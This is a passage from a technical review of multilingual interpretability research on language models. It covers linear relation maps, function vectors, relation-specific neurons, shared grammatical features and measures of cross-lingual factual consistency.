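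The result is less consistent in other models. The correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, and in Qwen3 8B the ordinary logit lens predicted better (0.79 against 0.66). Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and *β* for each relational map on the same subjects they used to score it. They acknowledge that a correlation cannot show whether the map uses the information their readout finds.

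Still, it suggests another explanation for a successful transfer. If the states for "Greece" and "Grecia" both contain ATHENS prominently and in the same form, a map fitted in English could extract it from either one. That would be good evidence that the languages share the representation of the subject, but the model could have separate capital-of operators for English and Spanish prompts.

In a second experiment, Rohweder and colleagues exchanged parts of the maps for two relations, capital and largest city. They used 22 countries, such as Australia and Brazil, where these are different cities and the model knows both. The map's offset stayed the same, while the matrix came from one of three relations:

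| Offset | Matrix from the same relation | Matrix from the other city relation | Matrix from currency | No matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 correct | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 correct | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The largest-city matrix was as good as the capital matrix at producing capitals, as long as it was paired with the capital offset. The offset seems to largely determine which relation the map computes, while the matrix brings in information about the country. The evidence comes from few countries, and even the complete maps recovered only 12 of the 22 answers.

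If matrices are partly interchangeable between relations within English, then the second of the four relationships, where English and Spanish have the same matrix but different offsets, would be only weak evidence for a common capital-of operator. Much of the information about the relation is in the offset, which is also where a constant difference between languages would appear.

### How to test for a common map

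A direct test would be to fit a capital-of map on eight countries in English and apply it to the model's hidden states for the Spanish names of other countries, such as "Grecia" and "Alemania". These states should come from the country's name alone. In "La capital de Grecia es", the request for the capital comes before the country, so the state at "Grecia" may already contain that request. Using bare names should reduce accuracy only slightly, since Hernandez and colleagues found that their English maps worked about as well on states from bare names.

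The test should score whole words and record the language of each answer. If the map produced "Athens" from the hidden state of a Spanish text, that would mean it found the right capital but kept the English output. Scoring only the first token can also hide failures. Rohweder and colleagues found this when they tested which university a person attended, because the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people.

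The transferred map needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A map fitted in Spanish | how well any linear map does on these subjects |
| The English map with a shift *d* estimated from other nouns | whether a constant accounts for the difference |
| The English map with a transformation *A* fitted on other nouns | whether a change of coordinates accounts for it |
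| The capital offset with a matrix from another relation | whether the matrix is specific to capital-of |
| An English "is known for" readout applied to Spanish states | how much transfers without the relation |

If the English map does well on Spanish subjects but the readout that ignores the relation does equally well, the result supports the idea that the two languages share representations of subjects. It is little evidence about whether they share the relation's linear map.

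Running the map backwards would separate a constant shift from a change of coordinates. Hernandez and colleagues call this test causality. To make the model give a different object, *o*′ instead of *o*, they change the subject state by

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. (In practice they use an approximate inverse that ignores the matrix's weakest directions.) For English capitals, this succeeded in 92–94% of cases. The formula uses only the difference between two object states, so constant language differences cancel. In the two-dimensional example, the change from ATHENS to ROME is Δ*s* = (−1, 1). Added to the shifted Spanish state for Greece, (2, 3), it gives (1, 4), which is exactly the Spanish state for Italy. Added to the swapped state, (1, 2), it gives (0, 3), and the answer remains ATHENS. An English edit that worked on Spanish states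 would therefore suggest a common matrix even if the uncorrected English map failed.

A test of the relation itself should hold the subject fixed. Subtracting the English offset for largest city from the English offset for capital should leave what distinguishes the two relations and cancel most of what marks the output as English. A researcher could add this difference to the Spanish largest-city map and apply the modified map to countries such as Australia and Brazil. If the answers changed from the largest city to the capital, shared representations of the countries could not explain the change, because the Spanish subject states would be the same.

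If one map failed to work across languages, the result would be harder to interpret. The estimation method could be at fault, since Valer and colleagues found that trained probes often detected linear relations that maps built from derivatives missed. The fact might also be too rare in one of the languages. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in OLMo's training text. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score. In OLMo 7B, maps were consistently good once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. In the smaller OLMo 1B, the threshold was about 4,000.

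A poor Spanish map could thus result from too few Spanish sentences about Greece and Athens rather than from a separate operator. Merullo and colleagues warn that faithfulness can be high when a model keeps predicting the same token, so faithfulness alone might not reveal the problem. Comparing English and Spanish facts with similar counts would remove part of this confound. If Spanish maps were good for facts that are rare in Spanish text but common in English, the English text probably helped to form them.

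## Attention heads, neurons and features that serve a relation in several languages

Even identical linear maps in English and Spanish could come from different components, so researchers also look for the components directly. They find the attention heads, neurons or features that matter for a task in one language, then disable, activate or transplant them in another.

### Function vectors built from attention heads

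Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced a way to find the heads that carry a task and combine their outputs into one vector. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, applied this method to translation. Their prompts list English words with their French translations and end with another English word, such as "loan", which the model should translate as "prêt".

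The researchers first average each head's output over many of these prompts. They then corrupt the prompts by shuffling the French words, so that the examples no longer match. In a corrupted prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and record how much the probability of "prêt" rises. After doing this for every head, they keep the heads with the largest average effect and add up their average outputs:

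*v* = *ā*₁ + *ā*₂ + … + *āₖ*

This sum is the function vector. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples and checks whether the model carries out the task.

The corrupted prompts still contain French words, but in the wrong order. They already signal "answer in French", so a head that adds only that signal should do little to restore the right answer. The procedure therefore favours heads that signal "translate", which makes transfer to other languages more likely from the start.

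Laiyk and colleagues built separate vectors for translating English into French, German and Spanish, from about 5,000 word pairs each, in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya). They gave the models 120 other English words and measured how far each vector raised the rank of the correct translation in ten languages. The rank improved in all ten, mostly when they added the vector at middle layers. The largest gains were in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct translation had initially ranked far down.

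The same vector often promoted translations into several languages. For "password", Llama's probability for the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 0.214, while Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained 0.005 or less. The vector evidently contains a general instruction to translate, but its effect is not equal across output languages. Laiyk and colleagues also point out that a move from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement, even though the word is still far from being the model's prediction.

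Of the ten highest-ranked heads for each direction, eight were common to all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya, although each model has hundreds of heads. Every direction started from English, so some of these heads could be specific to English input. A test with vectors for French to German or Hindi to Arabic would show whether they are.

Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. With *u* as the vector scaled to length 1, full removal changes a state *h* to

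*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

This lowered the rank of correct translations, including those in languages not used to build the vector. Accuracy on 11 general benchmarks fell by at most 3 points, so the damage was fairly specific to translation.

### A function vector for detecting emotions

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model must name the emotions a sentence expresses, such as joy, fear or anger. They chose 20 attention heads using a simple extraction task and used the same heads for every language. They then made one vector each for English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian by averaging these heads' outputs over emotion prompts in that language.

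In the hardest condition, the list of possible answers also contained irrelevant words, such as colours and nations. Without a vector, Qwen3 8B answered "yellow" for a sentence that expressed fear, and its scores were close to zero in most languages. The scores below are averages of F1 over the emotions, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Vector added | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
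| none | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| from the same language | 48.6 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |
| from each of the other four (range) | 45.4–50.2 | 36.2–39.2 | 40.7–42.7 | 49.4–53.9 | 57.8–60.3 |

A vector from another language worked nearly as well as one from the same language, and for German, vectors from other languages always worked slightly better. Russian was the only language for which its own vector clearly worked best.

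The vector could produce these gains without encoding how to recognise an emotion. It could just make the model answer with an emotion word, and the model could then use the sentence to choose the right one. The example with "yellow" suggests that much of the improvement comes from making the model answer with an emotion word.

The vectors from different languages were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3 and 0.85–0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. Because they all come from the same 20 heads, part of this similarity could reflect what those heads output in any task. A vector built from the same heads for an unrelated task would provide a baseline.

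Neither translation nor emotion detection closely resembles the capital-of relation. Unlike a factual prompt, a translation prompt already contains the concept the model has to express, and an emotion-detection prompt lists the few possible answers. A function vector can specify a task without performing it, like the last-token states that Fierro and colleagues moved between factual questions. These results therefore support a shared representation of the requested task more than a shared relation operator.

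The method could be used to study something closer to factual recall, since Todd and colleagues also included factual tasks. A researcher could build a capital-of vector from Spanish examples such as "Italia: Roma" and add it to a Korean prompt containing only a country's name.

### Neurons found from English prompts

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to one relation regardless of the subject. They used 12 relations with more than 300 facts each from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and the country of a landmark.

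For each relation, Liu and colleagues collected English prompts that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They mixed these with four times as many prompts about other relations and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each prompt. They scored each neuron by how well this average alone separated the relation's prompts from the rest, and called the top 3,000 neurons, about 0.4% of those in the MLPs, specific to the relation.

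They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 other facts about the same relation, with different subjects. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The effect varied greatly between relations. For the constellation that a star belongs to, disabling only 50 neurons reduced accuracy from 80% to 50%. For a person's occupation, the model still answered about 20% of the questions correctly with 50,000 neurons disabled.

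The neurons also seem to compensate for one another. Across the 12 relations, the model still recalled 103 facts when the top 1,000 neurons were disabled, but not when the top 3,000 were. When Liu and colleagues disabled only the additional 2,000, the model failed to recall just 25 of these facts. The neurons for a relation are therefore not a fixed set in which each contributes separately, and a fact that the model still recalls in another language may nevertheless depend on some of the disabled neurons.

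For the multilingual test, the researchers translated the 50 held-out facts for each relation into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. They revised the questions when the 7B model got fewer than 30% right, although some relations in Chinese and Japanese stayed below that level. Disabling the neurons found using only English prompts lowered accuracy in nearly all the languages for most relations. This is evidence that English and the other languages depend on some of the same parameters.

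Results for the 13B model were mostly similar, but disabling the neurons for the country of a landmark reduced accuracy to zero in English while not doing so in German. A relation can therefore depend on certain neurons in English but not in German.

### A shared operator or general damage

A fall in accuracy could mean that the neurons compute the relation in every language, or that the model needs them for something more general. The English results are good evidence against general damage. Disabling random neurons had little effect, and average accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable until Liu and colleagues had disabled 3,000 to 10,000 neurons.

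But some neurons serve several relations. In the 7B model, the sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, partly because the two sets of questions were about many of the same people. Disabling the neurons for a person's sport also reduced accuracy on the position they play. Disabling the constellation neurons impaired answers about which continent a landmark is on, and Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location.

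In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about a person's mother rose when the researchers disabled the neurons for any of five other relations. When they disabled a larger set of 50,000 neurons for a company's headquarters, accuracy on every relation fell almost to zero, so at least some of those neurons must support general abilities.

The evidence is weaker in the other languages because the comparison with random neurons covers only English. Suppose disabling the chief-executive neurons reduced Spanish accuracy on chief executives from 60% to 30%. If disabling the neurons for musical instruments reduced it to 35%, only 5 of the 30 points lost would be specific to the relation. The model may also lose more accuracy from the same amount of damage in languages where its knowledge is weaker.

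Liu and colleagues found some evidence in English that rarer facts are more easily lost when neurons are removed. They compared facts the models still recalled after losing 3,000 neurons with facts they no longer recalled, and used an open text collection to estimate how often each fact's subject and object appear in the same document. The retained facts were more common for most relations in both models, but the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. If the pattern extends to other languages, a large fall in Japanese may reflect how rarely the model saw the facts in Japanese text.

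It is also uncertain what the neurons contribute to recall. Prompts about one relation have similar wording and the same type of subject, so a neuron could score highly because it responds to the word "CEO" or to companies in general. A neuron that responded only to English words would probably be inactive in a Japanese prompt, so disabling it would change little. The multilingual result therefore suggests that at least some of the neurons respond to more than English wording.

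The researchers searched separately for neurons specific to concepts such as COMPANY, to check whether the relation neurons respond to the subject's type. Some of these concept neurons were also neurons for related relations, such as a company's chief executive, but most neurons belonged to only one group. Even a neuron that responds only to the relation might detect the request rather than retrieve the object.

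A stricter experiment would identify a relation's neurons separately from Spanish and English prompts, then disable each set in both languages. In each language, it would also compare the effect with that of disabling neurons for other relations, much as von Rad and colleagues subtract a baseline when they test individual facts. If disabling either set of neurons for chief executives impaired answers about chief executives in both languages, and little else, general damage would be an unlikely explanation.

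### Swapping an operation inside a model

Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Features are directions in the model's states, usually learned by a separate network, and each is meant to correspond to one thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses features to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" and its French and Chinese translations.

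Researchers built a replacement model in which features stand in for the MLP neurons, and traced which features influenced the answer. In all three languages tested, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select a word in that language.

The researchers then changed the three parts separately:

| Part changed | Features put in | Result |
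|---|---|---|
| Operation | "synonym" for "antonym" | a word close in meaning to "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "hot" for "small" | the word for "cold", in the prompt's language |
| Language | another language's features | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first swap is the most relevant to relation operators. The synonym features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese. Swapping these features is more precise than patching a whole last-token state.

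Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had some advantage because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words.

The replacement model reproduces the original MLPs only approximately, and it takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it does not explain what determines which tokens the heads attend to. The swaps are a partial check because they alter the original model, but they required feature values well above normal. The relation is also an easy one, since "small" and "large" are common words and their opposition probably appears in the training text of all three languages far more often than most facts do.

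### Grammatical features

Grammar allows a wider comparison, because many languages mark the same contrasts, such as singular and plural. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model to find features.

They also trained a separate probe to detect each grammatical property in each language, such as past tense in German. For each probe, they estimated which 32 features most influenced its output, and compared these features across languages. Up to half were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different grammatical properties shared only 14% of their multilingual features on average, so the overlap between languages was not just a result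 of a few features that influence every probe.

To test how much the probes depended on shared features, the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

A probe does not show what the model uses, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a tense feature, for example, could turn a present-tense translation into the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical property and seldom affected others, but for some properties it usually failed.

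The interventions also had to be adjusted for each property and language. Setting a feature far above its normal range sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected a probe affected the model's output much less. The results show that the languages share some grammatical features, but the overlap of up to 50% does not mean that half of the model's grammar is shared.

The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the features could also reconstruct states from other languages, but they may still include fewer features for distinctions that English does not make. This could make the languages look more alike than they are.

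### Agreement when languages mark it differently

Languages differ in which grammatical contrasts they mark. Spanish has "hablo" for "I speak" and "habla" for "he speaks", while Swedish uses "talar" for both. English is in between, because only the third-person singular takes the ending "-s". In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used these differences to test when models use the same attention heads for different languages.

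They studied 29 languages in six models, mostly of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: he". The researchers ran each prompt with two pronouns, such as "he" and "I", and patched the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. They measured how much of the preference for the right form each head restored:

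(preference after patch − preference with "I") / (preference with "he" − preference with "I")

Here the preference is the score of the "he" form minus the score of the "I" form. A value of 1 means the head restored the preference completely. Repeating this for every head showed which heads matter in each language.

Among the 24 languages whose verb changed in the tested contrasts, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns the researchers exchanged and in which direction. The maps overlap substantially, but some heads could still matter in one language and not in another.

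The measure above does not work for Swedish because there is only one form to score. To include Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese in comparisons, Gidi and colleagues instead measured how much each patch raised the score of the expected form. These four languages had much less in common with the conjugating languages. In all six models, the important heads for English were more like those of the conjugating languages when the prompt required "speaks" than when both pronouns took "speak". Both conditions were in English, so the difference probably comes from whether the verb has to change.

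The maps show only that two languages use heads in the same positions. Gidi and colleagues ignored whether a head promoted or suppressed the right form, so a head with opposite effects in two languages could still increase the correlation. They also compared where the shared heads direct their attention and found an average similarity of 0.93 between languages. But they divided the prompt into only three parts, and in every group most of the attention went to the part labelled "other". Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so this comparison cannot distinguish well between similar and different roles.

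### Moving a grammatical contrast between languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a contrast learned in one language also works in another. They ran the tests on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Tiny Aya and mGPT in 15 languages, though not every language has every construction.

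For number agreement, they took pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which lead to "is" and "are". They trained a single direction *a* in the residual stream so that exchanging only the part of the state along it would change the verb. If *b* is the state for "man" and *s* the state for "men", and *a* has length 1, the new state is

*b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*)*a*

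Everything perpendicular to *a* stays the same. The researchers then used the English direction to swap singular and plural in pairs of Italian or Bulgarian sentences. This is a stricter test than comparing the positions of heads, because it works only if the Italian computation responds to the same direction found in English.

Directions transferred between languages for number agreement, for the gender of pronouns ("Mary lied because she") and for a construction that distinguishes "I know that she saw the" from "I know what she saw". The effects were significantly larger than in two controls. In one, the model had to associate the same contrast with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". In the other, the researchers applied a direction learned for one construction to another construction.

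The directions for number and for the "what" construction still worked when the researchers replaced the original answers with other grammatical continuations. This makes it less likely that these directions transfer only because they encode the particular words in the templates, which were translations of one another.

Transfer was generally stronger between languages with similar syntax. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less well, and for the "what" construction it made no detectable difference. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words, so the study cannot isolate the effect of syntax. Some transfer occurred even between languages with different scripts, which shared tokens alone would not explain.

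Boguraev and colleagues caution that a direction is only part of a mechanism. English has only singular and plural forms, while Arabic also has a dual form for exactly two. A direction for grammatical number found in English might therefore work less well in Arabic, but we could not learn from the weaker transfer how the model represents the dual.

The same distinction applies to relation operators. One direction can be enough for singular and plural, which need only two values, but capital-of has to produce a different object for each country. The agreement results still suggest where sharing is most likely. Capital-of means much the same in every language, so it resembles agreement between two conjugating languages more than agreement between Spanish and Swedish. Brother-of could be different in Mandarin, where a model might use the same components as in English to find the sibling but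 need another step to choose between the words for an older and a younger brother.

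## Why models answer the same question differently across languages

Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 7B answers with the Chinese name for Toronto. The example comes from Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, and errors like it suggest an argument against sharing:

1. If a model stores a fact once and retrieves it with one operator, its answers should agree across languages.
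2. Its answers often disagree.
3. Therefore the languages have at least partly separate storage or separate operators.

Answers can also differ for reasons other than storage and the operator. The model has to turn the name in the question into a usable subject state, recognise which relation the question is about, and turn the object into a word. A fault at any of these steps could produce different answers from one stored fact, so disagreement alone doesn't establish the conclusion. The rate of disagreement is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on the test.

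### Measuring disagreement

A simple measure of overlap divides the number of facts a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. This overlap rises with accuracy even if success in one language is unrelated to success in the other. In that case, a model that answers a proportion *a* of the questions correctly in each language has an overlap of *a*/(2 − *a*), which is 33% for a model that is right half the time and 82% for one that is right 90% of the time. The measure also excludes cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages.

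Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Each question comes with a list of *N* candidate answers, translated into every language, and the model ranks them by probability. P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The score for one question is a weighted average:

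score = *w*₁ P@1 + *w*₂ P@2 + … + *w*_N P@*N*

*w*_j = *e*^(*N* − *j*) / (*e*^(*N* − 1) + *e*^(*N* − 2) + … + *e*^0)

RankC is the average score over all questions. The weights fall quickly down the ranking, so agreement near the top counts most. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather* as Italian, English, Russian in English, and as italiano, ruso, inglés in Spanish.

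| *j* | Top *j* in English | Top *j* in Spanish | P@*j* | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | italiano | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | italiano, ruso | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.88, although both answers are wrong. If the Spanish ranking had been inglés, italiano, ruso, the Spanish answer would be right, but the score would fall to 0.33 because the top answers would differ.

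With ten candidates, a model that always gives the same top answer in two languages scores at least 63%. Two unrelated rankings would score about 16% on average, because their expected overlap is 10% for the top candidate, 20% for the top two, and so on. A score above 16% need not come from shared facts. The candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for" include Germany and Alexandria, and a model that ranks companies above places in both languages will produce some overlap.

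The first RankC scores, now mainly of historical interest, were low. Across 17 languages, they averaged 32% for both XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, and 25% for BLOOM-3b. The 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model was more accurate than the 560-million-parameter one (26% versus 21%), but its RankC score was only slightly higher (25% versus 23%). Consistency between two languages correlated more strongly with how many word pieces they shared than with how closely they were related. Qi and colleagues suggested that facts spread between languages mainly through shared word pieces.

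RankC remains in use, for instance in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

Two different answers to the same question can both be correct. Wang and colleagues point out that many questions in the dataset behind the first RankC scores have several right answers, such as which country borders a given one. Other disagreements may have little to do with language, since Qi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that multilingual models often change their answer when a question is rephrased within one language. A fair test of the argument would therefore compare disagreement between English and Spanish with disagreement between two English phrasings.

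### How large the gap is now

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested models on facts they had probably seen in only one language. They wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in just one of 12 languages and translated them into the other 11. The eight models they tested struggled with the translated questions, even when they could answer well in the original language. The models must have stored those facts in some form but couldn't access them from another language.

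von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, used 58,807 Wikidata facts in 12 languages as questions with four options each. On the test questions, OLMo 2 7B, which its developers trained mainly on English, chose the right option 47% of the time in nine widely used languages and 38% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Qwen 2.5 7B, a more multilingual model, scored 54% and 42%. OLMo was right in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the facts and Qwen for 5.3%.

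This last measure is strict, and each added language makes it stricter. If Qwen's success in each language were independent of the others, it would get about 0.03% of the facts right in all 12, far below the actual 5.3%. Shared storage could explain the difference, but so could famous facts that the model learned separately in every language.

On a set of questions based on the original RankC data, OLMo scored 37% and Qwen 44%. Both scores are higher than those from 2023, but the comparison is approximate because von Rad and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with their training data. On PolyFact itself, OLMo's RankC was 57% and Qwen's was 62%, but with only four options, unrelated rankings would score about 38%.

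Other tests give more favourable results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 models to write out answers in 17 languages after seeing three examples. Of the facts that Gemma 3 12B got right in at least one of two languages, it got 78% right in both. The figure was 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39% for OLMo 2 13B. With Gemma's average accuracy of 73%, the overlap would be about 57% if success in the two languages were independent.

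The gap is therefore small for well-known facts in strong multilingual models and large for obscure facts and for models trained mainly on English. None of these results covers a model released in 2026.

### Errors in the last layers

Wang and colleagues asked where in the network the wrong answers arise. They built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 relations. Each fact has a single right answer. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the answer always comes last. The researchers scored the whole answer.

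Researchers tested Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. English makes up about 90% of Llama 2's training text and 31% of BLOOM's. Both models were least consistent in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Chinese and Korean.

To trace how an answer develops, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states for two languages at each layer, under three conditions:

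| Pair of questions | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Different relations (Canada's capital, Spain's official language) | falls around layer 9 | falls around layer 9 |
| Same relation, different subjects (Canada's capital, Spain's capital) | falls from layer 12 | falls from layer 15 |
| Same fact | stays high until layer 28 | stays high until layer 19 |

The similarity between states for questions about the same fact rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers, even between English and Arabic. Early states resemble one another partly because many of the prompts end in a colon, but the first two rows show that only questions about the same fact stay similar in the middle layers. The relation appears to become distinct first, then the object, and the language of the answer last.

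Wang and colleagues then looked at facts that a model got right in English and wrong in another language. Under the logit lens, the correct answer rose in the middle layers, much as it did for questions the model answered correctly. In the last layers, a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it. When the model was asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, the English word "Ottawa" came first, but the model then output the Chinese word for Toronto. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model often retrieves the right object and then fails to convert it into the answer language.

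This would be a clear case of a shared fact behind inconsistent answers, but the evidence is limited. The researchers report average ranks and individual examples, not the share of errors that follow this pattern. They also selected facts that the model knows in English, which makes failures of access more likely and excludes facts that the model lacks altogether. The answer "Toronto" is also hard to explain by translation alone. The late layers also seem to add associations of their own, perhaps because Chinese text mentions Toronto more often.

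As a correction, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear map for each language, similar to the maps Hernandez and colleagues fitted for each relation. They fitted each language's map using 25 facts per relation that the model already answered correctly. The map starts at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and at layer 21 in BLOOM.

| Average accuracy | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
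| Original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the same number of facts | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |

The shortcut removed about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. The test included the facts used for fitting, but the model already answered those correctly, so they cannot account for the gain. The shortcut is imperfect and will miss some late errors, so these percentages do not measure how many late errors there are.

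### Errors before the answer forms

Lu and colleagues counted the errors of each kind that Llama 3.2 3B made on 477 facts in each of five languages other than English. The model answered 21% of these questions correctly without examples. For 22% of the errors, the correct English answer was the top word under the logit lens at layer 21. Lu and colleagues interpret the other 78% as failures to retrieve the object.

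The share of late errors is smaller than Wang and colleagues' account would suggest, but the two samples differ. Lu and colleagues did not limit their sample to facts that the model knows in English, so some of the 78% may involve facts it never learned.

The split also depends on the layer. The English answer was on top for 12% of the errors at layer 20, 22% at layer 21 and 51% at layer 26 (calculated from counts in the paper's appendix). In some of the layer 26 cases, the model may simply have answered in English. The matching rule was also generous, because it accepted any token that formed part of the right answer. Of the questions that the model answered correctly, 24% had no correct English answer on top at layer 21. Either the model does not always pass through an English answer or the lens does not always detect it, so a missing English answer does not prove that retrieval failed.

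The interventions provide better evidence. When Lu and colleagues asked the model directly to translate the English answers into the other languages, it got 56% right. They then computed the average difference at layer 21 between the states for translation requests and those for factual questions, and added it to the last-token state of a factual question. When the model had found the right English answer, this raised its rate of correct final answers from 40% to 68%. The model evidently did not fully use its ability to translate when it recalled facts.

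For the earlier failures, Lu and colleagues first looked at the attention heads. For each relation, they disabled the five heads that mattered most for English questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions in other languages that the model had answered correctly, which is direct evidence of shared components. On questions it had answered wrongly, disabling the heads made little difference. They take this to mean that the model had not used the English heads on those questions, though disabling heads can also do less damage when the answer is already wrong.

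They then built a recall vector by averaging last-token states from prompts that contained five worked examples, across all ten relations and all languages. They added this vector at layer 3 of prompts without examples. Although it contains no information about the fact in question, it made the model retrieve more correct English answers and use the English heads more. Adding both vectors together raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by almost 38 in the language with the lowest score.

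These gains show that the model already stored many of the answers it had failed to give. But part of the improvement may come from making the model give any factual answer at all, since its top prediction before the intervention was sometimes nonsense, such as "WHAT". Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the recall vector. The results cover only one small model.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why a model can retrieve one fact but not another in the same language. The study compared a fact's vector, taken from an English prompt, with the directions in which a model represents another language. Models retrieved facts more reliably when the two were closer to perpendicular. If they overlap, the language signal could interfere with the fact, even though the model stores only one copy of it.

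### Names the model does not connect

A model that cannot connect the Korean name of a country with its English name will have trouble retrieving anything about the country from a Korean question. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested this by taking English prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", replacing only "Paris" with its name in one of 52 other languages, and comparing the model's top predictions before and after.

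Both versions of the question state the relation in English and differ only in the language of the name, so any change in the prediction must come from the name. In XLM-RoBERTa and Llama 3, predictions changed most when the name was in a non-Latin script. In Llama 3.1 8B, consistency between the versions recovered from the middle layers onwards, then dropped at the last layer. Because the text around the name is always in English, this drop cannot be explained simply by the model failing to switch into the language of the question.

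Ai and colleagues also question the importance of shared word pieces. A version of XLM-RoBERTa with a vocabulary more than three times as large, and so fewer word pieces shared between languages, was slightly more consistent across languages.

Liu and colleagues studied names on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to translate the subject and object of every fact in KLAR, in both directions for each of 136 language pairs. In nearly all of the models, language pairs with better translation of subjects also had more consistent answers, with correlations above 0.7. For objects, the correlations were above 0.5. The amount of training text could explain part of this, since models should be better at both translating and answering questions in languages they have seen more of.

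They then looked at single facts, and called a fact aligned if the model got at least one of its four translations right. Fewer than 10% of the facts that failed this test had correct answers in both languages. But Llama 3.1 8B passed the test for 99% of facts and answered only 60% correctly in both languages, so for almost all of the other 40%, it could translate at least one of the names. The test is lenient, because translating the object in one direction is enough to pass, so it probably misses many poorly formed subjects. Still, connecting names across languages seems to be necessary for consistent recall, but far from sufficient.

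Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One replaces the subject's name with the English one, so that a Japanese question contains "France", and the other adds the English name in brackets. Adding it worked better:

| Model | Accuracy | With English name added | Consistency | With English name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 76% | 74% | 82% |
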